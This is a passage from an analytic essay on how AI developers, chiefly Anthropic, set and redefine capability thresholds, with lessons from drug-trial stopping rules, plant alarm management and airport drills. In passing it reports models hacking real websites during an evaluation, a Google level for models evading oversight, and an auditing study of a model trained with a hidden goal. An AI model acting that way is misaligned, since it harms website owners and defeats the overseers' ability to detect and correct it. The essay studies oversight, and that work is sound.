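The legal duties may not cover the thresholds that the public knows best. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework. OpenAI does the same through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that can go further than the law requires. A regulator might therefore be unable to enforce a strict promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, and companies have a reason to keep the legally binding text modest. METR (2025) published a template for a compliance framework, based mainly on the European code and secondarily on the California law, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

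## What a fixed threshold costs when the original model was wrong

Locking a hospital's alarm limits makes drift difficult, but it also makes mistakes in the model behind those limits difficult to correct. Whether locking a threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong model does compared with a drifting threshold. The earlier base case gives a way to estimate both.

### Four errors that a fixed threshold can't correct

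Whoever derived the threshold may have misjudged the probability of danger, the burden of responding, or the harm of a miss. The alarm will sound too often if danger is rarer or the response more burdensome than the model assumed, and too rarely if danger is more common or a miss is worse.

The test may also be a poor measure of the danger. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out general skills that a model for internal work didn't need. Model 2 might have set off an alarm tied to the researcher test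 even though it would barely have affected one tied to the index.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect gains in ability. Evaluators can then either treat a top score as a permanent alarm or disregard it.

The environment can change after the watcher has fixed her threshold. Suppose attackers learn to hide their preparations, so that dangerous cases look one standard deviation milder. The watcher from the base case would miss 12 percent of dangers instead of 1.6 percent. Her false alarm rate would stay at 56 percent, so her record would look normal until someone discovered a miss. If harmless cases began to look one standard deviation more alarming instead, her false alarm rate would rise to 88 percent, and she would notice within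 weeks.

Finally, a danger may be missing from the list. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI focuses on deliberate harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. By his account, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. He worries that people who pick a few threats to study will neglect the rest.

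| Error in the model | When it causes false alarms | When it causes silence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability or costs | Danger is rarer, or the response more burdensome, than assumed | Danger is more common, or a miss worse, than assumed |
| Poor stand-in measure | Harmless cases do well on an easy test | Dangerous cases do badly on the test |
| Changed environment | Harmless cases come to look worse, or defenses improve | Dangerous cases come to look milder, or defenses weaken |
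| Unlisted threat | Never | Always |

People notice false alarms and complain about them, but they notice a missing one only after a disaster. Most requests to correct a threshold will therefore come from people who find it too sensitive, even if errors in the model are just as likely to make it not sensitive enough.

### The price of keeping the threshold

In the base case, danger is present in 1 percent of periods, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and d′ is 2. The best threshold is then −0.156. The table shows the average loss per period, counting one false alarm as 1, for that fixed threshold and for one that has drifted to 1.5. It covers cases where the model's probability is right and cases where it is wrong.

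| True probability of danger | Fixed at −0.156 | Drifted to 1.5 | Best threshold for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 30.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 (as assumed) | 0.71 | 3.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

If danger is really a hundred times rarer than the model assumed, drift has done the watcher a favor. She would lose 0.56 per period by keeping her threshold and only 0.10 by letting it slide. But she doesn't know which probability is true. Suppose she thinks it is either 0.01 or 0.0001, and let *q* be the chance that the original 0.01 is right. Keeping the threshold saves 2.44 per period if the model is right and wastes 0.47 if it is wrong, so the two thresholds are equally good when

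*q* × 2.44 = (1 − *q*) × 0.47

The solution is about 0.16. If these are her only two choices, she should keep the fixed threshold whenever she gives the original model more than a 16 percent chance of being right, even if she thinks the model is probably wrong.

The expected loss depends only on her average estimate of the probability, and the break-even average is about 0.17 percent. Her average could reach that level even if she didn't believe the original model at all. If she thought the true value was almost certainly 0.0001, a 1.6 percent chance that it was 0.1 would be enough to favor the fixed threshold.

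The 16 percent also depends on how bad a miss is. In the middle column of the next table, the watcher assumed, perhaps wrongly, that a miss was as bad as 1,000 false alarms. In the last column, she used the correct ratio to derive her threshold, which then drifted upward by the same 1.66 standard deviations.

| True cost of a miss, in false alarms | Break-even *q* if she assumed 1,000 | Break-even *q* if she assumed the true ratio |
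|---|---|---|
| 100 | None; the drifted threshold always wins | 26% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 10% |

If the threshold was set using the right ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, the case for keeping it holds up fairly well across a hundredfold range of that ratio. A mistaken ratio does much more damage. If a miss is really only as bad as 100 false alarms, the original threshold was far too low, and drift improves it even when the probability was right. A company could make this mistake by setting its threshold for a minor response, such as extra testing, and later using the same threshold to trigger a six-month pause.

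These figures assume that somebody answers every alarm. As calculated earlier, the watcher's low threshold leads to a loss of 5.4 per period if tired responders answer only half of her alarms, compared with 3.15 if she used a threshold of 1.5 and responders still trusted it. A fixed threshold can therefore be worse than one that has drifted if people stop answering its alarms.

### What quiet periods justify

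Quiet experience can justify a higher threshold, but it takes a lot of it. Suppose the watcher starts with even odds between 0.01 and 0.0001, and someone checks every period and confirms that no danger was present. Each such period is slightly more likely if danger is rare, so after *n* of them the odds in favor of 0.01 are

(0.99 / 0.9999)ⁿ

Her confidence in the original model falls to 16 percent after about 167 periods. If she had started 90 percent sure of it, that would take about 388 periods.

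A hospital that checks daily could manage 167 periods, which would take five and a half months. A company that tested five AI models a year would need 33 years. Even then, it would learn little about the next model from the record, because the newest models can do things that the earlier ones couldn't.

Thresholds can drift before this much evidence accumulates. In the earlier simulation, a watcher who heard about her false alarms but never her misses had a threshold of 1.5 after 44 periods. Even if someone had confirmed that all 44 were free of danger, a watcher who began by giving the original model even odds of being right should have raised her threshold only from 0.19 to 0.31, and she would still give that model a 39 percent chance. She would lose about 1.29 per period with the drifted threshold, roughly twice the 0.62 she would lose by staying at −0.156.

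If danger really is as rare as 0.0001, a watcher who waits, keeping the fixed threshold for all 167 periods, loses more than one who let it drift to 1.5 at the start. The difference is about equal to the loss from 78 unnecessary alarms. When she reaches the break-even point, both thresholds lead to a loss of about 0.59 per period, while a threshold of 0.74 would reduce it to 0.40, so deliberately moving the threshold partway would be better than either keeping it fixed or letting it drift.

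All this requires someone to look for danger in the periods when the alarm was silent. If only one danger in ten is discovered, she needs about 1,670 quiet periods instead of 167. If none are discovered, a record without known disasters is equally likely at either probability, so it should not change her mind.

She could still learn a little about *p* from how often the alarm sounds, which would be in 56.6 percent of periods if *p* were 0.01 and in 56.2 percent if it were 0.0001. But she would need tens of thousands of periods to tell those rates apart. She could learn more from the exact strength of the evidence in each period, but only if her threat model correctly described what danger looks like.

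Most of the dangers that AI capability thresholds are meant to guard against are close to this condition. Years without an attack would not show whether the threshold was in the right place, as with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

### Anthropic's redefined thresholds

Anthropic has redefined its capability thresholds several times, and its reasons can be compared with this standard. A change may rest on new evidence about the danger or a better way of measuring it. It may also happen because people who have worked beside a technology for years stop finding it alarming. Nobody gives that as a reason, but one would suspect it if a change made the alarm harder to trigger, came as models approached the threshold, and cited no new evidence about the danger.

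The threshold for automated research has changed most often.

| Version | What counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| February 2026 | One level: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress was double the rate expected without AI's help and could accelerate further |
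| July 2026 | Same, but progress must also be double the fastest extended pace seen without AI's help, and further acceleration must seem likely |

#### The merged levels

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its two levels with one. Williams and Freund note that the new definition matched how the company had previously interpreted the upper level, so in effect the lower one disappeared. The lower level had required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company now only recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of that kind, though its own risk reports may address some of the same points.

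The policy's change log calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't explain the merger. A note that Anthropic published two weeks earlier suggests one motive. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

That is a real measurement problem, but being unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold is no evidence that crossing it is safe. A company in that position could look for a better test, or act as though the model had crossed, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2025. It had taken a similar step by promising sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. After the merger, however, no alarm remained between ordinary progress and a doubling of its pace.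 Anthropic seems to recognize the gap, since its current policy says it may be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses.

#### The 2026 rewordings

Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the overall pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. The April change, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), specified the overall pace. This improved the measurement, because a threshold with two readings lets a company choose between them after seeing the data.

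The change also ruled out the reading that would probably have triggered the alarm sooner. As Anthropic notes in the policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so researchers could double their productivity without doubling the overall pace. Anthropic said in its public note that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that brought the threshold closer to what the company had intended.

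The April wording had its own weakness, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. The July version added a comparison with a pace Anthropic had recorded, which an outsider with access to the data can check. It also made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose a company's fastest pace before AI helped was 10 points a year on some index. Without AI it would now manage 7, because good ideas have become harder to find, but with AI it gains 15. That is 2.1 times the pace expected without AI, which is enough under the April wording, but only 1.5 times the company's old record, which is too little under the July wording.

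Anthropic's reason was that AI may not lead to runaway progress if it only offsets a slowdown. This is a reasonable argument about the threat model, but it isn't new evidence that a company depending so heavily on AI for its research is safe.

The change took effect on July 8, and METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, which makes the timing awkward. Any pace that meets the July definition would also have met the April one, so the case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would have been at least as strong under the April definition. Better measurement and growing familiarity could both have led to the change, and readers can't tell from its text alone how much each contributed.

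#### Novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons originally concerned help to weapons programs. In April 2026, it covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, obtain and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered AI that can substitute for the scarce expertise currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. To meet this threshold, a model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

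The stated reason for the revision is that the new wording better matches the threat model of concern. The new wording is probably easier to apply, because evaluators can at least compare a model's work with a specialist's. It also widens the threshold in one respect, by including weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the April version required far worse effects.

But according to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors and still do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is close to the wording the company had dropped three months earlier. The models might not have met the old definition either, since it required more destructive weapons. Still, the revision made it fairly easy to conclude that the models do not meet the threshold, when the old definition could have led to a difficult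 argument.

Mowshowitz thinks a model replacing a specialist is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about watching only for that. A model could be dangerous without replacing anyone. If ten teams each have a 1 percent chance of success and a model raises it to 3 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10 to 26 percent, even though every team still needs its own expert.

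Studies could justify the narrower definition if they showed that teams without a top specialist nearly always fail, however much other help they get. The log contains no reference to such a study. Without one, the new definition seems to be a better measure of a narrower danger, and some of the dangers it leaves out may belong among the unlisted threats.

#### The missing weapons

The February rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing a danger from the list is equivalent to raising its threshold to infinity, because no result can then set off the alarm. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these weapons were unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm.

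There may be a good argument for the February removal. The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is usually getting the material, which an AI model can't supply with advice, and a radiological device would probably harm far fewer people than an epidemic. In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic says it chose dangers where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and where AI could plausibly make it possible in the near term. It lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. The removal may have been rational updating if Anthropic applied the same criteria, but nobody outside the company can confirm that without a stated reason.

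Anthropic thinks a law should require developers to test for cyberattacks, but its own policy has no threshold for them. The earlier policy kept them under assessment without making them a formal category, and the February version removed that mention. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with the danger in practice anyway.

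#### Why sound corrections can add up to drift

Most of the 2026 redefinitions made an alarm harder to trigger, and none cites new evidence that a danger is smaller than Anthropic had thought. Familiarity could explain this pattern, but so could people honestly correcting only the mistakes they notice. When a model comes close to a threshold, people at the company read the definition closely and find the ways it would trigger the alarm too early. They don't give the same attention to a definition that failed to trigger an alarm when it should have. Even if each correction is justified, the threshold will still rise over time, as it did for the watcher who heard only about her false alarms.

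Some of the changes added thresholds, however. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. In February 2026, it added another for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, which applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. A company that had simply grown used to danger would have had little reason to add a threshold that requires so little evidence. Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for sabotage of this kind, so a completely frozen list would have left it out.

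### Thresholds set in ignorance

One objection is that the original thresholds were never worth defending. If nobody knew how dangerous a capability was when they chose the number, departing from it later isn't an error, and there is no good reason to stick to it. Anthropic's history offers some support for this objection. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the original partly "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that those abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards.

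An arbitrary choice of threshold can still add fairly little to the average loss. If the true probability in the base case is 0.01 and the watcher guesses 0.1, her threshold will be too cautious, and her average loss will be 27 percent higher than necessary. If she guesses 0.001, her loss will be about 2.4 times as high as necessary. Letting a correct threshold drift to 1.5 makes it 4.4 times as high. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction therefore does less damage than that much drift, though a guess wrong by a factor of a hundred can do more.

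Even an arbitrary threshold, once fixed, makes a shift in standards visible. Because Anthropic published its definitions, anyone can compare the April and July versions and see that "could lead" to greater acceleration became "seems likely to lead" to it. Critics can then ask what the company learned in those three months.

A threshold guards against drifting standards only if it stays in place. If a company changes its tests, its baseline and its definition together, a reader can see that something moved but not by how much. A visible change may still be a good one, so someone has to judge the reasons for it. The original threshold therefore needs at least a rough threat model behind it, because otherwise critics have nothing to compare the new reasoning with.

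Mowshowitz doubts the written definitions decide much in practice. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made what look like good release decisions so far. But he wants them to honor a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because people hurrying to release a product will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count.

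His argument is strongest when obeying the alarm causes little disruption. The base case suggests that honoring a doubtful threshold is usually the smaller mistake if a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But if the response is a long delay and the threshold was little better than a guess, the company may be right that this crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic's first threshold for self-copying models may have been such a case. Anthropic still had to state in writing why it no longer thought those abilities called for stronger safeguards, and outsiders could disagree.

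## Rules for revising a threshold without letting it drift

Anthropic's policy specifies who approves a change to a capability threshold but not what evidence the change needs. A revision rule is a procedure, written in advance, that specifies when people may change a threshold, who may do it and what evidence they must show first. Watchers who adopt one commit to both the threshold and the procedure for changing it. They can still learn from new evidence, and if the threshold changes in a way the procedure doesn't allow, outsiders can see that somebody broke the rule.

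### Repeated looks at a drug trial

Statisticians who monitor drug trials have taken this idea furthest. A trial may run for years, and waiting until its planned end does harm if the drug is saving lives or killing patients, so researchers check the results along the way. They calculate a number called Z, which is the difference between the treated patients and the others, divided by the standard error of that difference. Researchers conventionally treat a Z outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 as evidence of an effect, because a drug that does nothing would produce one only 5 percent of the time.

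Each extra look at the data increases the chance of a false positive, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* explains. With five equally spaced looks, a useless drug will cross the 1.96 line at least once in 14 percent of trials. With twenty looks the figure is 25 percent, and with unlimited looks a crossing is certain eventually. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s, the difference in deaths between patients on the drug clofibrate and those on a placebo crossed the line three times in the first 30 months, but by the end the death rates were almost identical.

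Suppose a committee reconsiders an alarm threshold every quarter and revises it whenever the accumulated record differs from the threat model's predictions at the 5 percent significance level. Even if the model is right, the committee has about a one in seven chance of revising the threshold within five meetings.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, using a boundary that the researchers choose before the trial. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes three well-known boundaries. The table gives the size of Z that each requires at five equally spaced looks to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent.

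| Share of the data collected | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.00 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 3.00 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1.99 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary at any look is 2.04 divided by the square root of the share of data collected. It makes stopping on early data nearly impossible and keeps the final threshold close to the ordinary one. Pocock's boundary is easier to cross early but harder to cross at the final test. A trial whose Z finished at 2.2, its highest value, would succeed under O'Brien–Fleming and fail under Pocock.

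The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 heart attack patients either propranolol or a placebo, used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for seven looks at the data. In October 1979, Z was 2.24, above the conventional 1.96 but below that look's boundary of 3.86. In April 1981 it was 2.34, just below the boundary of 2.44. In October 1981 it reached 2.82, crossing the boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended nine months early. By then 188 patients on the placebo had died, compared with 138 on the drug. A looser boundary could probably have prevented some of the deaths in those two years, but this one was strict enough that the false leads in the clofibrate data would not have crossed it.

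### Spending a fixed budget of error

The original O'Brien–Fleming boundary assumes that equal amounts of new data arrive between looks, which rarely happens when committees meet on calendar dates. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the list of boundaries with a spending function. The total risk of a false positive, called alpha, is fixed at 5 percent, and the function specifies how much of it the researchers may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. The function rises from zero at the start to 5 percent at the end. At each look, the statistician sets the boundary so that the chance of crossing it for the first time at that look equals the function's increase since the last look. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* gives the equations.

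A version of the function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

alpha spent in each direction = 2 − 2Φ(2.24 / √*t*)

where *t* is the share of the data collected and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The number 2.24 makes the spending reach 2.5 percent in each direction at the end, one half for benefit and the other for harm.

*Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* describes a planned trial of whether killing a stomach bacterium prevents new tumors in patients who have had stomach cancer surgery. The researchers plan one interim analysis after about 33 new tumors and a final analysis after about 66. At *t* = 0.5, 2.24/√0.5 is about 3.17, and the function allows 0.15 percent in each direction, or 0.3 percent in total. The halfway result must therefore be so extreme that chance would produce it less than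 0.3 percent of the time. The final test can then use 4.9 percent, nearly the full 5 percent. Under a spending function that imitates Pocock's boundary, which *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* also gives, the researchers would have used 3.1 of their 5 percent by halfway.

If the early look happens after 40 events instead of 33, the same function allows 0.8 percent at that look and leaves a little under 4.8 percent for the final test. The plan provides for this recalculation. Researchers who use a spending function don't strictly need to fix the number or timing of looks in advance, according to *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*. They do have to fix the function in advance, and the results so far shouldn't influence when they look.

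This is a good model for revising an alarm threshold because it lets people reconsider as often as they like without increasing the risk of error. But it requires events to count, such as the 326 deaths in the heart attack trial. For a danger that has never occurred, there is no Z to compare with a boundary. A company could still set a similar budget by limiting how far its threshold may move in total. If it allowed 10 points of loosening on a test over five years, a series of small corrections, each reasonable on its own, would use up the allowance, and any further loosening would then require a new threat model.

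### Who may override a boundary

Crossing a boundary doesn't automatically stop a trial. A data monitoring committee, usually independent of the sponsor, sees the interim results and gives advice. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends that researchers state in advance who will see those results and who makes the final decision.

*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is a plan for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread within the abdomen. It fixes limits for the first look at the results, after 80 patients. It calls for ending the trial if fewer than half of the patients receiving the additional drug treatment complete their surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20 percent higher than in the comparison group. A committee made up of a surgeon,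 a cancer doctor and a statistician advises the researchers running the trial, who make the final decision. The researchers have to send the committee's reports to an ethics committee and tell it whenever they don't follow the advice.

Another trial left more to judgment. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* asks its committee to look for "proof beyond reasonable doubt", while acknowledging that nobody can define this precisely. As a guide, the committee uses a difference of at least three standard errors. The committee must also expect the result to change how doctors treat patients. The plan has no fixed schedule for looking at the data, because the number of looks hardly matters when the guide is so strict.

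Statistical theory also shows which overrides are harmless. A committee can continue a trial after the results cross the boundary for benefit without raising the false-positive rate, but declaring success before then does raise it. Similarly, if an alarm rule is designed to cap misses, sounding the alarm early doesn't weaken that protection, but waiting for more evidence once the threshold is crossed does.

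### Making loosening harder than tightening

Trials sometimes require less evidence of harm than of benefit. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone treatment after menopause, allowed a 2.5 percent risk of a false positive for the hoped-for benefit of fewer heart attacks and a 5 percent risk for harms such as breast cancer. In 2002, breast cancers crossed the boundary for harm and the overall balance of risks looked unfavorable. The researchers ended the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

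An alarm threshold can be made easier to tighten than to loosen. One safety officer could tighten it immediately on her own judgment, while loosening it would take new evidence, a written case and the agreement of someone outside her team. This counteracts complaints about the threshold, which mostly favor loosening it. In a milder version of this rule, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. It has made no similar promise about its capability thresholds.

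If loosening is too hard, a threshold can drift the other way. The United States introduced a terrorism alert system in March 2002 with five color-coded levels, from green to red. Officials could raise the level at little risk to themselves, but anyone who lowered it shortly before an attack would have been blamed. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle level, in nine years, and people can't learn anything about today's danger from a warning that never changes. In 2011 the government replaced the colors with alerts that have an end date.

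An end date suits a threshold tightened in a hurry, because the old value returns unless somebody makes the case for keeping the new one. Loosened thresholds could expire too, so that if everyone forgot about the change, the threshold would return to the more cautious value.

### Choosing when to revise

People are most tempted to loosen a threshold when something is about to cross it, so another design puts time between a revision and the decisions it affects. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the American Constitution, members of Congress can vote themselves a raise, but it takes effect only after the next election. A company could similarly delay looser definitions by 60 days and apply stricter ones at once. If Anthropic had followed this rule, its July 8 redefinition of the automated-research threshold would have taken effect on September 6, and its August risk report would have applied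 the April wording.

AI developers' schedules are weaker than this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a review at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also provides for a yearly review, and adds updates after material changes. Both exceptions are sensible because AI can change a lot in a year. But a powerful new model is the kind of event that would prompt an early review, at a time when the company has the most to gain from a looser rule.

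Deadlines can drift as well. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It thought the extra time had improved the tests. Its new policy doubled the interval to six months because, the company said, three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. That may well be right, but a model could then improve for twice as long between tests.

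### Running the old and new thresholds together

Before switching to a new threshold, watchers can apply it alongside the old one and study the cases where only one triggers an alarm. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did something similar before it redesigned its unemployment survey in 1994. It put the new questions to about 12,000 households for more than a year while the old survey continued, to estimate how much of any change in the unemployment rate came from the new questions.

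For rare dangers, a short parallel run is biased toward loosening the threshold. Suppose the watcher from the base case, whose threshold is −0.156, tries out a threshold of 0.5. Over 100 periods she will see about 25 false alarms that the new threshold would have avoided, but she has a 5 percent chance of seeing even one danger that only the old threshold would have caught. The trial will almost certainly look like a success, even though the new threshold adds about twice as much expected harm from misses as it removes from false alarms.

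Parallel running is more useful when a definition changes, because a company can report its results under both versions. If Anthropic had assessed its models in August under both the April and July definitions of acceleration, readers would have known whether the rewording affected the answer. If the two results had agreed, readers would have had less reason to suspect the timing of the change.

### Change control in process plants

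Refineries and chemical plants may have thousands of alarms, and operators can often change a limit from a keyboard. ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009, has plants keep a master list of their alarms. For each one, engineers record the limit, the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts and what the operator should do. An operator can "shelve" a faulty alarm, which silences it for a limited time before it turns back on automatically.

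A permanent change to an alarm goes through a procedure called management of change. American safety rules have required this since 1992 at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Before making a change, the plant must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and which operating procedures it alters, and someone must authorize it. Auditors can then compare the live settings with the master list to find unreported changes. An AI developer could keep the same kind of list for each capability threshold, recording the tests, the effort spent on elicitation and the baseline for comparison. Those parts moved most easily while the published wording stayed the same.

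A list of settings won't reveal an alarm that has stopped working. On December 11, 2005, gasoline overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London and caused a huge explosion. The tank's gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. The alarm limit was unchanged, so an audit of the settings alone would have found nothing wrong. Plants therefore also have to test whether the alarm sounds.

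### Lower thresholds with lighter responses

Some designs reduce the pressure on the main threshold by adding an earlier one, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026. Its framework already had Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which they updated for the change, that the new Tracked Capability Levels are meant to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

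One Tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the details of its own deployment. A model reaches the second level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards, which takes much less evidence than showing that it would.

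The lower levels also call for a lighter response. Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both kinds of level, but it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at a Critical level. The lighter response suits the weaker evidence. The lower levels also give the company practice, because models should reach them more often, and each time the company can learn whether its tests gave enough warning and how long the safeguards took.

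For each Critical level, Google sets an alert threshold meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, the company investigates. If it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the Critical level, it may update the alert threshold. This lets the people who have just heard an alarm change its threshold while they are still deciding what to do about the model, though the original alert may have been too sensitive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the Tracked levels an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

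Frequent crossings of a lower threshold could also lead a company's staff to take later warnings less seriously, for example a warning for a Critical level after three uneventful Tracked levels.

### Planting artificial dangers

Airports address the lack of feedback with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and if she misses the threat, she sees a message that she did. She therefore learns about some of her misses, and her managers can estimate how many she makes.

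Experiments suggest that this kind of feedback does move the threshold. In 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways of stopping people from missing rare targets in simulated baggage. Most failed, but they succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received full feedback. People then kept a better threshold through the long stretches with few targets and no feedback. In 2012, Schwark and three colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets. Those people then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if their threshold had fallen while their sensitivity stayed the same.

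Planted cases would stop the runaway threshold in the earlier simulation, but it would settle too high. Suppose one period in ten contains a planted danger and the watcher hears about each one she misses. Under Kac's rule, with equal steps for misses and false alarms, her threshold settles at about 1.7, where she misses 39 percent of dangers. To keep it at −0.156, each missed planted danger would have to move the threshold more than 300 times as far as a false alarm does.

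Drills may therefore be more useful for measuring a threshold than for training it. Suppose a supervisor plants 20 dangers and investigates if the watcher misses three or more. The chance of an investigation is less than 1 percent if the watcher's threshold is still −0.156, and 97 percent if it has drifted to 1.5. Without planted cases, the supervisor would wait about 2,000 periods for 20 real dangers.

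Real screeners are harder to measure because threats differ so much. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied the use of projected images to assess individual screeners and concluded that airports need to pool results over many images. They also recommended using a large library of threats that represent what screeners are supposed to find, and adjusting for each image's difficulty.

That last condition matters most for a danger nobody has seen. If the planted dangers are one standard deviation more obvious than the real ones, the watcher with a threshold of 1.5 will miss only 7 percent of the drills but 31 percent of the real dangers. The supervisor's test will then detect her drift only 15 percent of the time. In 2015, ABC News reported that American undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of these failures happened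 in body searches, which projected images don't test, but the case shows that overall detection can be poor even when one part of the job is regularly drilled.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a comparable drill. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Such an exercise can show that auditors are able to find one kind of flaw, and repeating it each year could show whether they are becoming less alert, though a flaw that arose by accident might look different from a planted one.

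Drills also tend to end before anyone has to make a decision that would cost the company money. A company can plant a fake test result that indicates danger and see whether its evaluators report it. But to test whether its executives would then delay a product for six months, it would have to let them believe the result was real until they had decided, and few companies would agree to that.

### Asking outsiders

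Outside review takes part of the decision away from people who would gain from a looser threshold. Under a rule Anthropic added on April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of a risk report, although the review may be private. The trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must have no close personal relationships there. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

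These powers cover the evidence about models, not the wording of the thresholds. The trust could have sent the August claim of "less than a factor of 2" to a reviewer, but it had no equivalent power over the July redefinition. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it has followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't assess whether the decisions were good. To make outside review work as a revision rule, the company could give the trust a veto over looser definitions, or at least require a reviewer to publish an opinion on each one before it takes effect.

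The reviews so far have had some influence. In May 2026, METR recommended more use of leading indicators and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The August report used leading indicators, though METR's advice may not have been the only reason.

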